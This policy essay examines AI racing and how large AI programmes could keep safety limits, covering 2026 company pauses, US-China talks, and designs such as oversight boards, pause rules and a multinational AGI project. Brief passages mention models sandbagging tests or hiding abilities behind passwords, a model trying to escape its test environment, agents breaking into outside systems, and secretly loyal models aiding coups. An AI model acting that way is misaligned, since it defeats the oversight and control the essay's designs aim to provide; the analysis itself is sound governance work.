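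An agreement would also need verification. Katzke and Futerman don't expect an agreement covering AI in general to work, because military and civilian systems look much alike and inspectors might learn too many military secrets. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, because these would need exceptionally large data centres, though they acknowledge that more efficient training could make such projects easier to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

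Inspections might even make a race more dangerous if the agreement failed. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the most precautions when nobody knows who is ahead, but they recognised that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### Does a lead buy caution?

Defenders of an American project reply that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead large enough to give up some of it for safety. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that democracies should not help it catch up (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, concede that centralising development could extend the American lead and give developers more "breathing room".

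The race model partly supports this argument. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's caution equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, again capped at 1. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses caution of 0.3, so a rival that abandoned all precautions could only draw level.

The leader in a race may choose to use its advantage for something other than limits. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed after the Americans learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the United States reached no agreement to limit atomic or hydrogen bombs while it alone had them.

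A more encouraging example is the pause in nuclear testing by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which began in November 1958 and lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. But President Eisenhower's science advisers thought a halt would help preserve the American lead.

The Manhattan Project set one safety threshold. Some of its physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower. They place this after Germany's defeat. But Katzke and Futerman quote Compton as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which suggests that Germany was still in the war. Either way, the calculations took little time, so we can't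 tell from this episode whether the project would have kept to the threshold if that had meant a long delay.

AI companies with a lead have sometimes used it to be careful. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had held back an early version of Claude in 2022 partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. In 2026 Anthropic also held back its Mythos-class models while it built safeguards. Both times, Anthropic delayed a release but kept developing new models.

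### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rivalry removed a built-in limit here, without any government demanding it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can still pause when it is well ahead, but it decides what counts as a significant lead.

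Some companies nevertheless paused work that summer after their agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools, and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

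These companies paused work while competitors could continue, so rivalry had not removed all restraint. But they did so after embarrassing incidents that had drawn in regulators and Congress, and most of the pauses lasted only weeks. OpenAI had apparently resumed at least some of the paused work by late in the year, when AISI tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace development and promised to match the commitment. Evaluators need not slow a company much, but the other two steps could, and nobody undertook those alone. Mark Zuckerberg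 of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

The US government is better placed to coordinate a slowdown, because it could bind every American developer at once. Trump has refused, saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he added that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful".

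### Is China racing to AGI?

Leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described his company's aim similarly. But Chinese companies can pursue AGI, as American ones do, without their government running a crash programme.

The government's published plans are more general. In 2017 the State Council set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focused on spreading existing kinds of AI through industry, public services and daily life. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. A government could pursue all of these goals without aiming for AGI.

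Several Chinese developers also publish the weights of their most capable models. A state that expected AGI to bring a decisive military advantage would have good reason to stop them, so the releases are some evidence that China does not expect this. They are not strong evidence, because giving models away helps companies that are behind win users, and the government could forbid it later. China's opposition to American chip controls is just as ambiguous, since China also needs advanced chips for ordinary commercial AI.

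A secret programme might still exist. Barnett and Scher warn that developers can make a model perform badly on tests or hide its abilities behind a password. They suggest watching data centres and chip supplies, and checking whether leading researchers have stopped publishing. The last method worked in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission and guessed that the Americans were building a bomb.

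There is therefore strong public evidence that Chinese companies are seeking AGI and that their government wants to lead in AI, but the evidence that the state is racing to AGI is weak. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, titled his chapter on the supposed race "The most dangerous fiction". Acting as if there were a race could start one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If the United States announced its project as a race, Beijing would have better grounds for fear than it has now.

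### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides were due to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI.

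Before travelling to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments aimed to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of this requires either country to develop AI more slowly, which may be why both could accept it.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve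 humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA noted that neither government included this agreement in its written statements after the talks.

If Bessent's account is right, Trump agreed with a rival to something close to a limit that his Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. But the understanding with Xi is looser than Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still "involved" in the decision. Liao told VOA that unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on a narrower rule, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments at least put it in writing.

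The meeting did not end the rivalry over chips. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to the newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

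The promise about military decisions would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. Satellites can find a large data centre, but to check whether an officer had really considered a machine's advice, China and the United States would need to examine each other's command systems, which neither is likely to allow.

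## How could a large AI programme be designed to keep its limits?

A large AI programme is most likely to keep a limit if its sponsor cannot remove it without others' agreement. Most designs for an American project do poorly by this standard, because the president could undo important safeguards without much outside help. The design that does best in theory would require the United States to share control with eight other countries.

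### Seven safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse based her design for a centralised project on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She considers how to make such a project less dangerous, and takes no position on whether the US government should run one. She announces four priorities but sets out three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI systems more capable than people, that is, to make them behave as intended. It should be ready to give up the race for AGI if alignment proves too hard. It should also plan from the start for success, including how the United States could use its advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty.

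She then proposes seven features:

| Feature | How it would work | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model shows a listed ability | Staff |
| Emergency pauses | Any member of staff, or the president, can halt a training run | Staff and project leaders |
| Board oversight | Independent experts must approve large training runs and new internal uses | Staff, project leaders and the president |
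| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check safety practices, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Staff and project leaders |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty on AI | Governments, if they sign one |
| Intelligence and scenario planning | Analysts outside the development teams track rivals and plan for crises, including a coup by insiders | Nobody directly |
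| Automated research plan | The Board approves limits on how much authority AI systems have over research, and on how far they may speed it up | Staff and their AI systems |

The first feature would get bad news to the programme's leaders quickly. It is modelled on an alert system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who objected to a safety decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and someone else could present the case to protect their identity. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests widening whistleblower law. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", but that is hard to prove when the catastrophe may never happen.

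The pause rules make stopping much easier than starting. A technician who saw a model trying to break out of its test environment could halt training through one designated official, who would have no contact with the model, so it could not persuade them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. To resume, engineers would have to give the Board a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The Board would vote on such cases before and after the main stage of training, before the project used the model internally, and before the model got access to more systems, with a supermajority needed for each approval.

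Only the Board could directly overrule a president who wanted to go ahead. Congress would give it the legal power to forbid training or internal use, which the Interim Committee of 1945 never had. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The department has to respond to the safety board's recommendations but may reject them, whereas the AGI project would have to follow its Board's decisions.

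A president could still try to change the Board's members. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers perhaps the closest precedent for her Board. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. In January of that year Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the kind of official who might audit the project. Congress could make dismissals less useful by requiring a supermajority of all the Board's seats, filled or empty, and by banning temporary members. Each empty seat would count as a vote to stop, and the president would need the Senate's approval to fill it.

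The larger gap is in what the Board may decide. Hastings-Woodhouse confines it as far as possible to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. She leaves the strategic use of AI to policymakers and puts the concentration of power outside the scope of her paper. A model that accurately sorted Americans by political opinion could therefore pass every checkpoint.

She also accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A government that had started the project to win a race would then have a strong reason to ask Congress to weaken the Board.

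### One project or several?

A single project would give regulators one organisation to watch. It could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing, without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances to build a dangerous system by mistake.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these advantages against the power such a project would have. Forethought is a research institute that studies how society might handle very advanced AI. Its researchers expect a single project to reduce racing among Western companies, but they think the effects on the race with China and on the security of the weights could be good or bad. For example, a single project would be easier to defend than several, but spies would also try harder to get in.

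The main worry about a single project is that it could concentrate power. When several companies develop frontier models, each has rivals who understand the technology and would gain from exposing its misconduct. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models to the public, whereas a single project could keep them for itself. A president also has limited time, so a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several would.

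Lawmakers could design a single project in ways that reduce these dangers. Forethought suggests confining it to the first stage of training and to safety testing, and making it share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Congress could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon.

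That argument is persuasive about monopoly. A government would have to end competition by taking over companies that can go to court and talk to the press. An official may be able to remove an internal check just by rewriting a directive. The argument is weaker about particular uses, because a government can switch developers, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

Forethought concludes, with a good deal of uncertainty, that centralisation would probably do more harm than good. The researchers say they could be wrong for several reasons, including that regulation might fail to control a race between separate companies. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One version they like would keep the companies separate instead of merging them, but require each to get approval from a central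 body, something like Hastings-Woodhouse's Board, before training a much more capable model.

### Guarding against a seizure of power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, addresses the danger she left aside. People planning a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups have failed because too many refused. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. The researchers worry about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems that an insider has trained to have secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable models.

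One proposal is that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties. No one should be able to command the most powerful systems alone. Several institutions should have access to advanced AI, so that each can watch the others.

Unlike most of the seven features, these would restrict the sponsor's use of a model that works perfectly. But retraining can remove a refusal, so the rule against one-person command would have to cover changes to training as well as orders to the finished model. Illegitimate power can also be hard to recognise. If a president alleged fraud and ordered AI-controlled security forces to take custody of voting machines, whether the order was lawful might depend on a court ruling that the model could not verify, just as it cannot verify a warrant for surveillance.

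A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* raised, without endorsing it, the more cynical possibility that leaders who feared a coup by somebody else might install their own allies to supervise the AI laboratories and call it a safeguard. Dividing command among five people achieves little if one politician chose them all, so they would need to be appointed by different authorities, such as the president, the opposition in Congress and the courts. American judges might, however, object to Congress or the courts sharing in military command.

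### Two programmes that began with a purpose

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has one of the clearest purpose limits of any large scientific programme. Its founding convention, which twelve states signed in 1953, requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Every member state must accept any amendment to the convention in writing. A government that disliked these limits could leave, but even the largest contributor could not remove them alone.

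The clause has lasted for more than 70 years, and CERN remains an open civilian laboratory. CERN's sponsors gave up little by accepting the clause. High-energy physics offered no obvious weapon, and Britain and France kept their bomb research in national establishments that the convention did not cover. Openness also had practical advantages. Large accelerators were becoming too expensive for most European countries to build alone, and an organisation that did no military work could include West Germany alongside neutral Sweden and Switzerland. Isidor Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb with Fermi in 1949, helped to start the project in 1950 when he called for a regional laboratory during a UNESCO meeting.

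CERN therefore passes the test of who could remove the limit, but no member seems to have strongly wanted to. The convention also lets governments use the published results as they like.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy launched the Human Genome Project in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA. James Watson, who first led the NIH part, promised to spend a share of the budget on studying the project's ethical, legal and social consequences. The share began at about 3 per cent and rose to 5 per cent at the NIH. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum there, so the agency could no longer go below that without a change in the law.

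The money paid for research on privacy, genetic testing and discrimination. Some of this work contributed to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars American health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. But the Act came five years after the project finished and does not cover life insurance. The ethics researchers had no power to stop or redirect the sequencing. The programme gave the sponsors a cheap way to answer fears about eugenics and discrimination without slowing the project.

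The Human Genome Project's rule on publication was harder to keep, because a competitor could use the data. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed at a meeting in Bermuda to release new DNA sequences within about a day, and funding agencies made prompt release a condition of their grants. Two years later a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the genome first and sell access to its database. The public project sped up but kept publishing. The rule survived partly because free data made it harder for any company to control the genome, which helped the sponsors compete.

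In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral prefers this history to that of nuclear weapons as a guide to directing AI towards public benefit. A fixed share of the budget for ethics research would be fairly easy to win in an AI programme too. But the research would restrain the programme only if it fed into decisions. Congress could, for example, require the programme's board to answer the researchers' findings before each vote.

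### An Apollo programme for AI

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a public, civilian-led programme modelled on the Moon landings. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They think a secret, military project would put power in a few hands and make the public more suspicious of AI. They point out that nuclear power had killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but still lost the American public's trust, partly because people associated it with the bomb.

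The proposed programme would develop AI and spread its use through society. It would pay for AI education and for advice to small businesses, similar to the government offices that help farmers adopt new methods. It would also fund civilian uses in health care and schools, technical approaches that companies neglect, safety research, shared data and new power stations. Diplomats would try to keep the programme from starting a militarised race with China.

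The main difficulty with relying on this model is that openness does not itself limit use. The law that created NASA in 1958 left military space work to the Pentagon, and the government flew secret spy satellites while NASA prepared to send astronauts to the Moon. A civilian AI programme could similarly coexist with a classified one that used its results. Chessen and Martell expect their programme to strengthen defence as well as the economy, so they might not see this as a failure.

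They respond to demands for more secrecy by arguing that knowledge of how to build these models has been spreading worldwide since 2017, and that the country that applies AI best will gain more than the one that tries to keep it secret. Openness matters for built-in limits because it lets outsiders see when officials drop one. But unless Congress required openness by law, a president could classify part of the programme without anyone else's approval.

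### A project devoted to safety

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond proposes keeping the urgency of the bomb programme but changing its goal. The leading AI companies would have to take part in a joint venture run by officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The venture would coordinate the companies' plans, build secure government data centres, make the companies collaborate on safety research, open large models to outside scientists and train models for the government's own needs.

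Hammond sorts research into three tiers by risk. Companies could continue low-risk work as before. For medium-risk work, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept audits and keep their weights private. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centres disconnected from outside networks. The tiers might depend on how much computing a training run uses, and officials would lower the thresholds if developers found more efficient methods.

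The obvious objection to this safety project is that it would build dangerous models on purpose, which Hammond openly acknowledges. He wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies could afford, and to train some to behave badly, so that researchers can study the dangers years before such models reach the market. He accepts that the project might accidentally produce a superintelligence, but he thinks it is better to test for that danger under controlled conditions, where researchers might catch a hostile system early or find solid grounds for shutting the project down.

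His reply made more sense in 2023. He expected several billion dollars to buy a clear lead over the companies, but they now spend so much that the government would struggle to get far ahead of them. He would also let the government train models for its own use without giving anyone outside it a say in what those models do. Even if the project's stated purpose were safety, a later administration could use its most capable model for something else.

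### A CERN for AI

People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually mean a laboratory that several governments jointly fund, but they disagree about its purpose. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used the comparison for a plan to build very large AI data centres in partnership with companies. A closer copy of CERN would exclude military work, publish its research and require every member to agree before changing either rule.

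Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) objects that AGI is a general-purpose technology whose uses are likely to be mainly commercial, unlike the scientific work CERN was set up to do. CERN's members gave up little by agreeing to its clause against military work, because they could do weapons research elsewhere with different machines. A government that agreed not to use AGI for military purposes would give up much more. A duty to publish results is also risky if they include the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks.

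Supporters can answer by narrowing the laboratory's task. It could study safety and interpretability (how a model's internal workings produce its answers), publish its methods and keep the weights of dangerous models private. Governments would probably accept this narrower task, and the limit might last as well as CERN's has. But the limit would apply only to the laboratory, and companies or national programmes would build the most capable models without it.

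A forum post, *An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an international project that governments would pay for and a board of scientists would govern. The governments would have no authority over the project and no part in choosing the board. No sponsor could vote to remove a limit, although any of them could stop paying. The post describes its own plan as naive.

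### Sharing control between countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more detailed and includes a draft treaty. The institute's earlier note leaned against a single project, but this paper tentatively favours an international project over private development or a project run by the United States alone. Nine countries would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to chip-making. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project. Other countries that agreed to stop such training would receive cheap access and a share of the profits.

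The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so it could run the project from day to day. Major decisions, including what the model is trained to value, how the project deploys it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block a major decision. The other countries could not act without the United States, because they would have at most 48 per cent of the votes between them.

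Hardware would back up the voting rules. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders could shut them down with switches. These measures are meant to keep the American government from seizing the project once it has built AGI, a protection that Britain's veto under the Quebec Agreement lacked.

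The encryption is vulnerable because a computer has to decrypt a model to run it. American engineers might capture a working copy, or American troops might reach the data centres before an ally used a switch. Forethought proposes the encryption only if it is technically feasible. The protected chips that some engineers hope to develop would help. If the United States openly seized the model, it could also lose the engineers its partners had sent and the Dutch machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips.

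It is also unclear why the United States would sign. Forethought answers that signing would let the country share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply, while keeping control of most decisions. Its allies could also threaten to withhold equipment if it went ahead alone. Forethought concedes that such threats seem far-fetched now, but argues that governments might act very differently if they thought AGI was close. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" in November 2026 suggests that the American government is far from accepting such an agreement.

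The plan borrows from Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, members' votes depended on how much they used the system, and COMSAT, a private American company, managed it for the first 15 years. Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001. It is good evidence that the United States will share control of a valuable technology if it leads at the start, but weaker evidence about AGI, because a satellite network did not give its owner much power over the other members.

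The draft treaty is also temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This keeps the founders from fixing the rules permanently before they understand the technology. But the most important negotiation might then take place after the United States had AGI and needed its partners much less.

### Stopping a programme and preventing its misuse

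The designs differ mainly in how many independent people or governments stand between the sponsor and an unrestricted model:

| Design | Main limit | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Single project with a Board | No major training or internal use without approval | Congress by law; the president, with the Senate's help, by replacing members |
| Apollo model | Public, civilian-led work | The president, unless Congress had made it law |
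| Hammond's safety project | The riskiest training only in secure government sites | The officials who set the tiers, unless Congress had fixed them |
| Close copy of CERN | No military work and a duty to publish | All member states together |
| Multinational AGI project | Joint approval of the model's values and deployment | The United States with at least five other founders |

To stop a programme completely, an authority must control all of its data centres and every copy of its models. That control would also let it use the whole programme for its own purposes. If several companies or countries hold the models, no single authority can misuse or halt them all. For instance, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 did not stop its competitors.

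The conflict is milder if the rules for stopping differ from the rules for going ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would let one person halt a training run but require a supermajority to resume it, and the multinational plan gives partners separate off switches but requires joint approval to go ahead. This works well for training, where a mistaken pause usually causes only a delay. It is riskier for a model that already helps to run air defences or a power grid, because shutting it down could itself cause a disaster. A foreign partner with an off switch could also use it to extract concessions. Weapons engineers face much the same dilemma in the always/never problem, since a nuclear weapon must always work when its use is authorised and never otherwise.

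A simple calculation shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose each of five officials would mistakenly refuse a legitimate use 5 per cent of the time and mistakenly approve a misuse 20 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Approval needed | Legitimate use blocked | Misuse approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 5% | 20% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 5.8% |
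| Four of five | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| All five | 22.6% | 0.03% |

Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates misuse but blocks more than a fifth of legitimate uses. Requiring four of five allows less misuse than a single official would and blocks fewer legitimate uses. The percentages are invented, and they matter less than the assumption that the officials judge independently. If one president chose five people who always agreed, the chance of approving a misuse would return to 20 per cent, however many signatures the rules required. Independent appointments therefore help more than extra signatures, but it is harder to get a sponsor to accept them.
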